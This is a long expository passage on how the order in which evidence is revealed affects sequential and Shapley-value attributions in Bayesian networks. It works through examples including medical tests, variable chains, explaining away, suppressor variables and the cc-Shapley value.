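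Switching to log-odds doesn't always remove the order dependence, though. Revealing a second copy of $Y$ after the first doesn't change the prediction, and neither does revealing a single coin flip in the parity example. This is true on any scale, so no scale can make those shares independent of the order. Log-odds also don't divide up the probability itself. A doctor who wants to know how many percentage points each test contributed still has to choose an order or average over orders.

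### When weights of evidence do not add up

The independence has to hold among infected patients and among healthy ones. Suppose the two tests remain independent among infected patients, but a healthy patient with a false positive on $A$ has a 50% chance of one on $B$, instead of 20%. Test $B$ still contributes 1.386 if it is revealed first, but only $\ln(0.8/0.5)\approx0.470$ after $A$. A shared hidden cause, such as a contaminated sample, could produce this pattern.

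Independence is sufficient but not strictly necessary. In log-odds, the interaction of two findings is

$$\ln\frac{P(x_i,x_j\mid x_S,Y=1)}{P(x_i\mid x_S,Y=1)\,P(x_j\mid x_S,Y=1)}-\ln\frac{P(x_i,x_j\mid x_S,Y=0)}{P(x_i\mid x_S,Y=0)\,P(x_j\mid x_S,Y=0)}.$$

Each logarithm measures how much more often the two findings occur together than they would if they were independent. If that excess is the same with and without the infection, the terms cancel.

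The target must also have only two values for the weights to be the same in every order. For example, a patient has two symptoms and one of three diseases that were equally likely beforehand. Each symptom has a probability of 0.9 under diseases 1 and 2 and 0.1 under disease 3, and the symptoms are independent given the disease. For disease 1 against the other two, either symptom has a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.5)\approx0.588$ if revealed first but only 0.093 if revealed second. This is because the first symptom makes disease 2 the main alternative to disease 1, and the second symptom is equally likely under both.

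The probability of disease 1 is just under 0.50, since diseases 1 and 2 explain the symptoms equally well. Adding the two separate weights of 0.588 would give 0.62, which is too high because "not disease 1" is a mixture of two diseases, and the symptoms aren't independent within that mixture. Comparing two single diseases, such as 1 and 3, avoids this problem.

In *Shapley Values and Bayesian Network*, Hadj Ali (2021) explains a Bayesian network's predictions in log-odds "in order to have an additive explanation". But in the network on the slides, one input adds no information about the target once another is known, so the change in log-odds from revealing each input still depends on the order. Hadj Ali then uses Shapley values to average these changes over all orders.

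### Averages over many cases

So far the evidence has belonged to one patient. If we instead average the steps over everyone the model describes, order dependence turns into a standard topic of information theory. Let the value function be the log-probability of whatever value $Y$ actually has. The average step of $X_i$ after $X_S$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(Y\mid X_S,X_i)}{P(Y\mid X_S)}\right]=I(Y;X_i\mid X_S),$$

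the conditional mutual information between $Y$ and $X_i$ given $X_S$. A single patient's step can be negative, since a false positive lowers the probability of the truth. The average can't be. For any order $\pi$, the average steps add up to the information that all the inputs together carry about $Y$:

$$I(Y;X_1,\dots,X_n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(Y;X_{\pi_k}\mid X_{\pi_1},\dots,X_{\pi_{k-1}}).$$

This is the chain rule for mutual information, and it is the cancelling sum from before with an average taken over it.

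With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Whichever copy of $Y$ comes first carries one bit, and the other carries none. In the parity example, the first coin flip carries none and the second carries one. With a prior of 0.5, the two medical tests together carry 0.636 bits. Test $A$ accounts for 0.531 bits if it comes first and 0.358 if it comes second. Test $B$ accounts for 0.278 if first and 0.105 if second.

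Those two tests are independent given the infection, and in log-odds their order didn't matter. Here it does. The average interaction works out as

$$I(X_i;X_j\mid Y,X_S)-I(X_i;X_j\mid X_S),$$

which is the information the inputs carry about each other once $Y$ is known, minus the information they carry about each other before that. For two tests that are independent given $Y$, only the subtracted term is left when nothing else has been revealed. On this scale, then, such tests can be redundant on average but never synergistic. The coin flips are the opposite case, since they are unrelated until someone reveals the parity.

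### Reporting interactions as separate items

If interactions cause the disagreement between orders, an explanation could list them. Gosiewska and Biecek do this in iBreakDown, an extension of Break Down that works as follows:

1. Compute each variable's step when it comes first.
2. For every pair, compute the interaction $\delta_{ij}(\varnothing)$, with nothing else revealed.
3. Put the single steps and the interactions into one list and sort it by absolute size.
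4. Go down the list and accept each variable or pair whose variables are all still unused.
5. Reveal the accepted items in that sequence, with both members of a pair together, and credit each item with the change at its step.

This works well in the parity example, where each coin flip scores zero alone and their interaction scores 0.5, so the explanation reports the pair as one item. It also removes the contradiction over the boy's age and ticket class on the Titanic. For two exact copies of $Y$, however, the two single steps and the interaction all have the same absolute size, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties.

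A more serious limitation is that the method looks for interactions only before any variable has been revealed. For the conditional probabilities in the infection example, the single steps are 0.400, 0.208 and 0.200, and the largest interaction is 0.124, so the method accepts all three variables separately and reports no interaction, even though contact's share can more than double depending on the order. The method also gives a pair only one number, which doesn't separate the variables' own effects from their interaction. Gosiewska and Biecek list that separation as future work.

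They tested how often the method finds interactions on 28 data sets with two-valued targets. For each data set they trained a random forest and three gradient boosting models, with trees one, two and three levels deep. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A one-level tree uses a single variable, so a sum of such trees is additive. They explained 50 observations for each model and data set, which gave 5,600 explanations.

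| Model | Explanations with at least one interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosting, one level | 15% |
| Boosting, two levels | 33% |
| Boosting, three levels | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

Gosiewska and Biecek write that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions, but the counts in their own tables add up to 2,036 explanations with interactions, or about 36%, which is still a large share. In the monks-problems-2 data set, the method found interactions in every explanation of the random forest and the three-level model, in 18 of 50 for the two-level model, and in none for the additive model. Models that could represent interactions also predicted better on this data set.

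The 15% for the additive models seems more likely to come from the scale of the predictions than from correlations in the data, which is Gosiewska and Biecek's explanation. The package overwrites columns with the observed values, and for a truly additive output this gives an interaction of exactly zero, however correlated the inputs are. But boosted classifiers usually add up their trees in log-odds, and converting the sum into a probability creates interactions, as it did for the two medical tests. If the scale is the cause, it also produces some of the interactions reported for the deeper models.

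### Weights of evidence as explanations

Another response is to explain predictions in weights of evidence from the outset. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) does this for a breast cancer data set, using a model that treats the measurements as independent given the diagnosis. For one tumour, the prior log-odds and the cells' radius and area all slightly favoured a benign diagnosis. Concavity and compactness strongly favoured malignancy, and the model predicted a malignant tumour. The independence assumption is doubtful because radius and area measure almost the same thing, so the model counts some of its evidence twice. The weights still explain the model's prediction correctly.

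The fuller version of the method, in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, also handles targets with many values by ruling out groups of classes in stages. For example, an explanation might first show why the evidence favours viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it favours flu over other viral diseases. At each stage, the user sees the prior log-odds and a weight for every feature or group of features.

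Each feature's weight is conditional on the features before it, so the paper acknowledges that the order might affect the weights. It suggests using known independencies to choose an order, or otherwise picking one at random or sorting the features by weight. Where the conditional probabilities are too hard to estimate, it treats the features as independent given the class. Each feature's weight is then the same in any order, but only because the approximation ignores the dependence that made order matter.

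Ten machine learning practitioners tried the method in a user study. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they answered questions about a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, but participants could still answer questions for which the priors mattered. Seven also answered accurately when asked to explain why the model had ruled out certain categories. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. The study had no comparison group. It also didn't examine the order of the features, and the stages that participants found helpful were stages in ruling out classes.

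*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which 302 people judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three price classes, also without the prediction.

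| | Prediction and its weights | Its weights only | Weights for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with a correct prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. People who saw the evidence for every class had the best Brier scores and took no longer than the others. All three groups saw weights of evidence, so the experiment compares ways of presenting them and can't show whether weights of evidence work better than another kind of attribution. Hiding the prediction was apparently enough to make people follow the model's mistakes less often, since the two groups that didn't see it hardly differed in how often they followed them.

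Le and colleagues define the total evidence for a price class as the sum of the separate weights of the house's features. With three classes, this sum has the same flaw as in the three-disease example. Their model treats the features as independent within each class, but they may still be dependent among all the houses outside a given class. The total can therefore differ from the actual change in the log-odds, even though every individual weight is correct.

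## Variables whose information passes through other variables

The graph of a Bayesian network is enough to predict some steps, without any of its probabilities. If the variables in $S$ screen off $X_i$ from the target, then

$$P(Y=1\mid x_S,x_i)=P(Y=1\mid x_S),$$

and $X_i$ contributes exactly zero when it comes after $S$. The prediction doesn't move at all, so this is true on every scale. The same variable may still contribute something if it comes earlier, as an outbreak at the patient's workplace does in the infection example when the contact history isn't yet known.

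The local Markov property gives some of these zeros directly. Once all the parents of $Y$ are known, the non-descendants of $Y$ contribute nothing, as long as none of its descendants are known. Other revealed sets require d-separation, which follows from the local Markov property, as *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2022) notes. The graph determines which steps contribute nothing in a given order, but it gives no reason to prefer one order to another.

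A variable that isn't screened off can still have a zero step in a single prediction. Suppose a test comes back "inconclusive" equally often with and without the infection. That result contributes zero, but a positive result from the same test could have contributed a lot.

### A chain of three observations

Three binary variables, far, middle and near, form a chain in that order leading to the target $Y$. Each of the four variables equals 1 with probability 0.5. Far agrees with middle with probability 0.75, middle agrees with near with probability 0.75, and near agrees with $Y$ with probability 0.9. We observe that far, middle and near are all 1.

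The arrows can run towards $Y$ or away from it. If they run towards $Y$, near is its only parent, so by the local Markov property near screens off the other two variables from $Y$. If they run away from $Y$, every other variable is its descendant, so applying the property to $Y$ gives no independence. Applying it to middle, whose parent is now near, again shows that middle is independent of $Y$ given near. The two graphs represent the same joint distribution and give the same steps.

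With no evidence, the probability that $Y=1$ is 0.5. If near is known to be 1, the probability is 0.9. If only middle is known to be 1, near is 1 with probability 0.75, so the probability that $Y=1$ is $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$. If only far is known to be 1, middle is 1 with probability 0.75, so the probability that $Y=1$ is $0.75\times0.7+0.25\times0.3=0.6$. When several variables are known, only the one closest to $Y$ affects the prediction, because $Y$ is independent of the more distant variables given its value.

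| Order | Far | Middle | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far, middle, near | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Far, near, middle | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Middle, far, near | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Middle, near, far | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Near, far, middle | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Near, middle, far | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.283 |

Far contributes 0.1 when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders, and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.033. Whether far deserves any credit depends on what one wants to know. Removing it would not change a prediction made from all three observations, but it is informative when it is the only observation available.

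### How the variables share the gain

The averages follow a simple rule that works for a chain of any length. Number the variables from the nearest, 1, to the farthest, $n$. Let $g_k$ be the prediction when variable $k$ is the closest one known, and let $g_{n+1}$ be the prior. The gain from having variable $k$ instead of only the next one out is

$$d_k=g_k-g_{k+1}.$$

If the closest variable in $S$ is number $m$, the prediction has moved by

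$$v(S)-v(\varnothing)=d_m+d_{m+1}+\dots+d_n.$$

The gain $d_k$ appears in this sum exactly when $S$ contains at least one of the $k$ nearest variables. So in any order, whichever of those $k$ variables comes first collects the whole of $d_k$, and the others get none of it. When all orders are equally likely, each of the $k$ variables has the same chance of coming first. On average they split $d_k$ equally, and variable $i$ receives

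$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=i}^{n}\frac{d_k}{k}.$$

In the example, all three variables share the first gain of 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, equally. Middle and near share the next 0.1 equally, and the last 0.2 goes to near alone. The attributions are therefore $0.1/3\approx0.033$ for far, $0.1/3+0.1/2\approx0.083$ for middle and $0.1/3+0.1/2+0.2\approx0.283$ for near.

This is also a solution to the airport problem, a cost-sharing problem from 1973. Suppose four aircraft need runways that would cost 8, 11, 13 and 18, and the airport builds one runway long enough for all of them. All four split the first 8, the three larger ones split the next 3, the two largest split the next 2, and the largest pays the last 5 alone. They pay 2, 3, 4 and 9 in total. Near corresponds to the largest aircraft, since a runway long enough for it is long enough for the rest.

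The derivation assumes only that the prediction depends on the closest known variable, so the rule also works in log-odds, where the shares are 0.135, 0.356 and 1.706. Changing the scale does not remove the order dependence, just as with two copies of the target.

Unlike runway costs, the gains can be negative. Suppose middle had been 0 instead of 1. The prediction with all the evidence would still be 0.9, but middle alone would now give 0.3. The shares become 0.033 for far, −0.117 for middle and 0.483 for near. The change in middle raises near's share by 0.2, even though middle is irrelevant once near is known. This happens because the average includes orders in which middle first lowers the prediction and near then raises it.

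Collecting redundant evidence also changes the shares. If near is the only observation, it gets the full 0.4. Adding middle reduces near's share to 0.3, and then adding far reduces it to 0.283. The posterior is 0.9 in all three cases, so a reader who compares shares across data sets with different inputs could easily think that near had become less informative.

### When nobody observes the variable in between

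In practice the intermediate variable is often hidden. Suppose $Y=1$ has a prior probability of 0.5, and $Y$ affects $F$, which is present with probability 0.8 if $Y=1$ and 0.2 if $Y=0$. $F$ affects several indicators, each of which is positive with probability 0.9 if $F$ is present and 0.1 if it isn't. We don't observe $F$, but we observe that all the indicators are positive.

The indicators carry information about $Y$ only through $F$. If $q$ is the probability of $F$ given the indicators revealed so far, then

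$$P(Y=1\mid x_S)=0.8\,q+0.2\,(1-q).$$

One positive indicator raises $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9, which puts the probability of $Y$ at 0.740. A second one raises $q$ to 0.988 but the probability of $Y$ only to 0.793. No number of indicators can raise it above 0.8, because that is the probability of $Y$ when $F$ is known to be present. The last column below shows the result of incorrectly treating the indicators as independent given $Y$.

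| Positive indicators | Correct probability of $Y$ | Treating them as independent given $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.958 |

With two indicators, whichever comes first contributes 0.240 and the other contributes 0.053, so each averages 0.146 over the two orders. Order also matters in log-odds, where the first indicator adds 1.046 to the log-odds of $Y$ and the second adds 0.295. If $F$ were the target, each would add $\ln 9\approx2.197$ to its log-odds in either order, since the indicators are independent given $F$. Whether order matters in log-odds can therefore depend on which variable is the target, even with the same evidence and network.

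### The Digital Consciousness Model

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure on a much larger scale. The model estimates the probability that a system, such as a language model or a chicken, is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. The observations are 206 indicators, such as whether the system can delay gratification and whether it consists mainly of carbon-based molecules. The indicators are evidence for 20 hidden features, such as intelligence and self-modelling, mostly through 70 hidden subfeatures. How strongly each feature counts towards consciousness depends on the "stance", a scientific theory or informal view of consciousness. The researchers run the model separately for 13 stances and average the results.

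With a prior of 1/6 and equal weight on each stance, the model gives a probability of consciousness of 0.006 for ELIZA (a simple chatbot from the 1960s), 0.08 for language models from 2024, 0.47 for chickens and 0.85 for humans. Shiller and colleagues don't endorse these figures because the figures depend heavily on the prior. They put more trust in comparisons between systems and in whether the evidence raises or lowers each probability.

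The model assumes that the children of each variable are independent once we know their parent's state. So if we could observe a feature directly, revealing its indicators would not change the probability of consciousness any further. Because we can't, indicators of the same feature are partly redundant, and how much each one changes the probability depends on the order in which we reveal them.

In the model, Shiller and colleagues rate each link by its "support", how much more common the child is when the parent is present, and its "demandingness", how rare the child is when the parent is absent. When both ratings are "strong", the child has a probability of 0.75 with the parent and about 0.11 without it. Suppose a feature and two indicators attached directly to it all have these ratings. From the prior of 1/6, the first positive indicator raises the probability of consciousness by 0.227,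 to 0.393. The second raises it by 0.143, to 0.536. Certainty that the feature is present would raise it only to 0.574.

The researchers want some of this redundancy. They imagine testing a system's linguistic ability with 20 tests of syntax and two of semantics. If every test counted separately, syntax would outweigh semantics just because it had more tests, so they give syntactic and semantic competence a subfeature each. Suppose $Y$ has two such hidden children, with the numbers used earlier for $F$, and one has 20 positive indicators while the other has two. In log-odds, the 20 indicators together contribute 1.386 and the two contribute 1.341. An average syntax test gets 0.069 and an average semantics test gets 0.671. A test can therefore get a low share simply because there were many others like it.

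Some indicators may be related in ways that their shared parent doesn't capture, which creates a risk of double-counting. Shiller and colleagues illustrate this risk with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. They argue that the hidden layer partly protects against double-counting because the evidence passes through a shared subfeature. The numbers for $F$ support this. If the two indicators are copies of each other, the correct probability is 0.740. The model with the hidden layer gives 0.793, while a model that attached both indicators directly to $Y$ would give 0.890.

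That protection doesn't extend to the features themselves, which connect directly to consciousness. The model can still count correlated features twice, and it can't represent a theory on which two features matter only in combination. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest adding correlations between features in later versions.

They break down their results by stance, prior and system, and say the model could also be used to identify influential indicators. Revealing the indicators one at a time would be one way to do this. The experts gave probabilities that a system has each indicator, and the software randomly turns these into yes-or-no values hundreds of times, so an attribution would have to be calculated for each run and the shares averaged. The averaging over the 13 stances is easier to handle. If the indicators are revealed in the same order for every stance,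 the change an indicator makes to the combined probability is the weighted average of the changes it makes under each stance. This does not hold for changes in log-odds.

### Does a variable get more than those it screens off?

In the chain, each variable had a larger average share than the ones it screened off. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give a theorem to this effect. Their value function measures how well a model that uses the variables in $S$ predicts the target over a whole population, not the prediction for one case. They require that the model perform best only when it gets $P(Y\mid X_S)$ right. Under this condition, adding a variable to $S$ never lowers the value, and leaves it unchanged exactly when the variable is independent of the target given $S$.

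They also assume that the graph is faithful, so every open path carries information. Parents and children of the target therefore never have a zero step, so a single zero step shows that no arrow joins a variable to the target. In the chain, near is the only variable without a zero in its column. A variable with no path to the target has only zero steps.

The theorem about shares says that if $X_j$ screens off $X_i$ from the target, but $X_i$ doesn't screen off $X_j$, then $X_j$ has the larger Shapley value. To prove it, Ma and Tourani write the difference between the two Shapley values as a weighted sum of

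$$v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})$$

over all sets $S$ that contain neither variable. Adding $X_i$ to $S\cup\{j\}$ changes nothing, so $v(S\cup\{j\})$ equals $v(S\cup\{i,j\})$, which is at least as large as $v(S\cup\{i\})$.

The proof wrongly assumes that if $X_j$ screens off $X_i$ when nothing else is known, it also does so alongside every other set $S$. This can fail when $S$ contains a common effect. In the example of the patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test, suppose we also observe a symptom that is very weakly related to diabetes. Breakfast is independent of diabetes whether or not we know about the symptom, so the theorem would give breakfast the smaller share. But once the glucose reading is known, breakfast matters a great deal to the prediction, because both breakfast and diabetes affect the reading. If the symptom is weakly enough related to diabetes, breakfast gets the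 larger share. The theorem is correct if we also require that $X_j$ screens off $X_i$ whatever else is known, as it does in a chain.

Ma and Tourani's ranking doesn't carry over to explanations of single predictions, which they leave to later work. Suppose a scan is clearly abnormal for a sixth of patients, slightly abnormal for a third and normal for half. The probability of disease in these groups is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so the prior is 0.5. A note in the file records only "abnormal" or "normal". For a patient with a slightly abnormal scan, the note alone gives a probability of 0.7, and the scan gives 0.6 with or without the note.

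If the note is revealed first, it contributes +0.2 and the scan contributes −0.1. If the scan is revealed first, it contributes +0.1 and the note contributes nothing. The note's average contribution is therefore 0.1, which is the entire change in the prediction, and the scan's is zero, even though the note contains nothing that isn't in the scan.

### When several variables do the screening together

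Screening off a variable often takes several others together. A group can do this even if each member has a smaller Shapley value than the screened-off variable. Ma and Tourani prove this with an example in which the target is the sum of three independent causes $A$, $B$ and $C$ plus noise, and another variable $D$ is the same sum plus separate noise. All the causes and noise terms have the same variance. The value function is $R^2$, the proportion of the target's variance that a linear regression explains.

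| Variables known | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| One cause | 0.250 |
| $D$ alone | 0.563 |
| Two causes | 0.500 |
| Two causes and $D$ | 0.625 |
| All three causes, with or without $D$ | 0.750 |

$D$ adds no information once all three causes are known, but its Shapley value is 0.255, compared with 0.165 for each cause, because it is a good substitute for the causes in the many orders where some of them are still missing. Keeping only the three inputs with the largest values would keep $D$ and drop a cause, which would explain 62.5% of the variance, while keeping the three causes would explain 75%. $D$ is also neither a cause nor an effect of the target, so a large Shapley value is not evidence of a causal role.

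In a second example, a redundant variable has a larger Shapley value than the whole Markov blanket combined. A four-valued variable $C$ determines the most likely value of each of two binary variables, $A$ and $B$, and each takes that value with probability 0.95. The target is usually 1 if $A$ and $B$ match and usually 0 if they don't. Knowing only $A$ or only $B$ is almost useless, as with the two coin flips, but $C$ predicts both well. Ma and Tourani measure performance by the proportion of correct guesses, and find a Shapley value of about 0.22 for $C$ and 0.09 each for $A$ and $B$.

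This measure doesn't meet their own condition, since evidence can change a probability without changing the best guess. If we use the proportion of variance explained instead, $C$ gets 0.315, while $A$ and $B$ together get slightly more, 0.330. But the conclusion still holds if we strengthen the link by raising 0.95 to 0.99, which gives $C$ 0.404 and $A$ and $B$ together 0.241.

### Removing a variable along with its connections

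*Rigorous Explanation of Inference on Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) seems to reach the opposite result for redundant variables. Its method, GraphShapley, explains predictions from Markov random fields, which are probabilistic models with undirected graphs. In such a graph, a variable's Markov blanket is its set of neighbours. One of the paper's theorems states that every variable the target's blanket separates from the target gets a value of zero.

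GraphShapley and sequential conditioning treat missing variables differently. In sequential conditioning, a variable whose value we haven't revealed stays in the model, and information can still pass through it. GraphShapley deletes the variable and its edges, which also cuts off any variable connected to the target only through it. It takes connected pieces of the graph that contain the target and measures how close the target's distribution in each piece is to its distribution in the full graph. Closeness is the negative of the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A variable's attribution is the average loss of closeness from deleting it from the pieces that contain it.

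Liu and colleagues justify the zero by the definition of the Markov blanket: given the blanket, the target is independent of the rest of the graph. But their method never fixes the values of the variables in the blanket, so the zero doesn't follow. In the chain without far, with near unobserved and middle equal to 1, the probability that $Y=1$ is 0.7 in the full graph and 0.5 if we delete middle. Middle therefore has a value of 0.169, although near is the whole blanket of $Y$. The paper's own algorithm also searches beyond the target's neighbours, which would be pointless if every variable there had a value of zero. The zero would be right if the blanket were always known, just as far and middle contribute nothing once near has been revealed.

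Near carries no evidence of its own in this example, but GraphShapley gives it 0.085 because deleting it disconnects middle. Liu and colleagues intend the method to credit such connecting variables. In a citation network where the model predicts each paper's research area, they credit a paper from a different area than the target because it connects the target to informative papers further away. Sequential conditioning gives no credit to an unobserved variable, however much information passes through it.

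However, the values no longer add up to the total improvement. Near and middle together get 0.254, but the total is 0.169. Deleting either one loses the same information, and the method counts that loss for both. Liu and colleagues prove that this can happen, attribute it to the removal of edges, and leave open whether any method can measure the importance of connections with values that still add up to the total.

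A test of GraphShapley on nine networks removed the evidence from every variable, then restored it only for the quarter that the method ranked highest. On Cora, one of the citation networks, the predictions differed from the originals by 0.119 on average, compared with 0.218 for a version that sampled parts of the graph at random and 0.831 for a random ranking. GraphShapley had the lowest error on all nine networks. The test depends only on which variables rank highest, so it supports using the method to find influential variables but can't show whether the sizes of their shares are meaningful.

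## Causes that share an observed effect

In the chain, revealing the variable near made the other two variables irrelevant to the target. Revealing a variable can also make another one relevant, as revealing the glucose reading made breakfast relevant to diabetes.

The usual form of this pattern is explaining away, which Druzdzel and Henrion (2013) describe in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, a paper from 1993. Given an observed effect, a rise in the probability of one cause makes the other causes less likely. In their example, a crop turns out extremely well, and then we hear that the weather was extraordinarily good. This makes it less likely that the farmer used an efficient fertiliser, although fertiliser and weather are independent.

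### An alarm with two possible causes

Suppose a burglar alarm $G$ rings exactly when there is a burglary $Y$ or a power cut $C$. The two causes are independent, and each has a probability of 0.1. One night the alarm rings and there is a power cut. How much does each observation contribute to the probability of a burglary?

The alarm rings with probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Every burglary sets it off, so hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary to $0.1/0.19\approx0.526$. Learning about the power cut then returns the probability to 0.1, because the power cut would have set off the alarm with or without a burglary. If we learn about the power cut first, the probability stays at 0.1, and hearing the alarm doesn't change it because we already knew the alarm would ring.

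| Order | Alarm $G$ | Power cut $C$ | $G$ in log-odds | $C$ in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G, C$ | +0.426 | −0.426 | +2.303 | −2.303 |
| $C, G$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.213 | −0.213 | +1.151 | −1.151 |

Together, the alarm and the power cut leave the prediction unchanged, yet each has a sizeable average share. Using log-odds removed the order dependence for the two medical tests because the tests were independent given the infection status. That condition fails here because, on a night without a burglary, the alarm rings exactly when there is a power cut. The alarm is ten times as likely with a burglary as without one, so it adds $\ln 10\approx2.303$ to the log-odds when it is revealed first, and revealing the power cut then subtracts the same amount.

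### When one cause lowers the probability of another

Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, a paper from about 1990, give the exact condition for explaining away. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent causes that are either present or absent, with a bar for absence, and let $c$ be the observed effect. If no other causes are involved, learning that $a$ is present lowers the probability of $b$ exactly when

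$$P(c\mid a,b)\,P(c\mid \bar a,\bar b)<P(c\mid a,\bar b)\,P(c\mid \bar a,b).$$

For the alarm, the left side is $1\times0$ and the right side is $1\times1$. If the two sides are equal, the causes remain independent given their common effect. This happens, for example, when each cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect and the effect does not occur.

If the inequality points the other way, learning that one cause is present raises the probability of the other. In Henrion and Druzdzel's example, smoke suggests combustion, which requires both flammable material and a source of ignition. Suppose each of these is present with probability 0.1, and smoke appears with probability 0.9 if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. Seeing smoke raises the probability of an ignition source to 0.17, and then finding flammable material raises it to 0.50.

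An unobserved third cause can reverse whether learning about one cause raises or lowers the probability of another. In an example from Druzdzel and Henrion, an effect has three causes, $A$, $B$ and $X$, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Once we observe the effect, learning that $A$ is present raises the probability of $B$ from 0.651 to 0.664. If we already know that $X$ is present, learning that $A$ is present lowers the probability of $B$ from 0.561 to 0.553, and if we know that $X$ is absent, it lowers it from 0.856 to 0.832. The graph shows that learning about $A$ can change the probability of $B$, but the direction of the change depends on the model's probabilities and on what else we have revealed.

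Explaining away can also happen twice in a row. Henrion and Druzdzel describe Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and might have a cold or be allergic to a cat. In their model, the sneezing raises the probability of a cold from 0.08 to 0.52. Harry then notices small paw prints on the furniture, which suggest a cat and lower the probability of a cold to 0.27. Next, he hears a small dog bark in the next room. This suggests that a dog left the prints, which makes a cat less likely and raises the probability of a cold to about 0.45.

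A sequential attribution in this order therefore credits the bark with +0.18 towards a cold. If Harry had heard the bark before seeing the prints, its contribution would have been zero. Most participants in Henrion and Druzdzel's think-aloud study also judged a cold less likely after learning of the paw prints, and more likely again after learning of the bark.

### Suppressor variables

The power cut is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about burglaries by itself, but it helps us interpret a variable that does. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to decide whether a reading is unusually high.

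A suppressor can be very useful for prediction. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) consider a target that is either −1 or 1. One input, $X_1$, is the target plus a disturbance, and the other, $X_2$, is the disturbance alone. Subtracting $X_2$ from $X_1$ recovers the target perfectly. If the target and the disturbance have the same variance, a linear regression on $X_1$ alone explains 50% of the target's variance, a regression on $X_2$ alone explains none, and a regression on both explains all of it. Averaging over both orders gives $X_1$ 75% of the explained variance and $X_2$ 25%.

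Researchers have long disagreed about whether $X_2$ should receive that 25%. Haufe and colleagues argue that a feature should receive a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they call the statistical association property. Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for various popular explanation methods in a version of this example with correlated noise, and show that most violate the requirement.

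*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem in simulations designed to contain suppressors, but notes that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe apply this criticism to Shapley values that use conditioning. Their main example is the breakfast before a glucose test, where the reading is

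$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

with $C$ for carbohydrate intake, $Y$ for diabetes and $U$ for random noise. Intake follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25.

A patient has a reading of 140 and ate a large breakfast with 100 units of carbohydrate. The reading alone raises the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to 0.61. Learning about the breakfast then lowers it to 0.02.

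| | Glucose reading | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Step if revealed first | +0.464 | 0 |
| Step if revealed second | −0.127 | −0.591 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.169 | −0.295 |

Breakfast gets a negative share although it is independent of diabetes. The sign depends on how much the patient ate. With the same reading and an average breakfast of 60 units, the probability of diabetes is 0.93 and breakfast gets +0.160, because the reading is now harder to explain without the disease.

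Martin and Haufe plot these shares for many simulated patients, and high carbohydrate intakes tend to get negative values. Breakfast and diabetes both affect the glucose reading, and neither affects the other. Someone who saw only the plot might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, and they couldn't rule that out from the data without causal knowledge.

### Intervening on the context

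Martin and Haufe's solution is the cc-Shapley value, short for "causal context". For each step, they divide the variables into the one whose importance they are measuring, $X_j$, and the context $S$, which contains the variables that come before it in the order. Sequential conditioning observes both. The cc-Shapley value observes $X_j$ but intervenes on the context:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_j,\mathrm{do}(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(x_S)].$$

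Here $\mathrm{do}(x_S)$ means setting the variables in $S$ to their observed values by intervention, which removes all arrows into those variables from the graph. The expected value of a yes-or-no target is the probability of yes. Averaging these steps equally over all orders gives the cc-Shapley value. Other causal versions of the Shapley value intervene on different variables or restrict the orders.

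In the alarm example, setting $G$ from outside is like pressing the alarm's test button. A ring we caused ourselves provides no information about burglaries or power cuts, so learning about the power cut afterwards doesn't change the probability of a burglary. The power cut contributes 0 in both orders, so its cc-Shapley value is 0.

The alarm still contributes 0.426 when it comes first. When it comes second, the context is the power cut. No arrows lead into $C$, so causing a power cut gives the same prediction as observing one, and the alarm contributes 0. Its cc-Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.213. The shares now add up to 0.213, although the evidence did not change the probability of a burglary.

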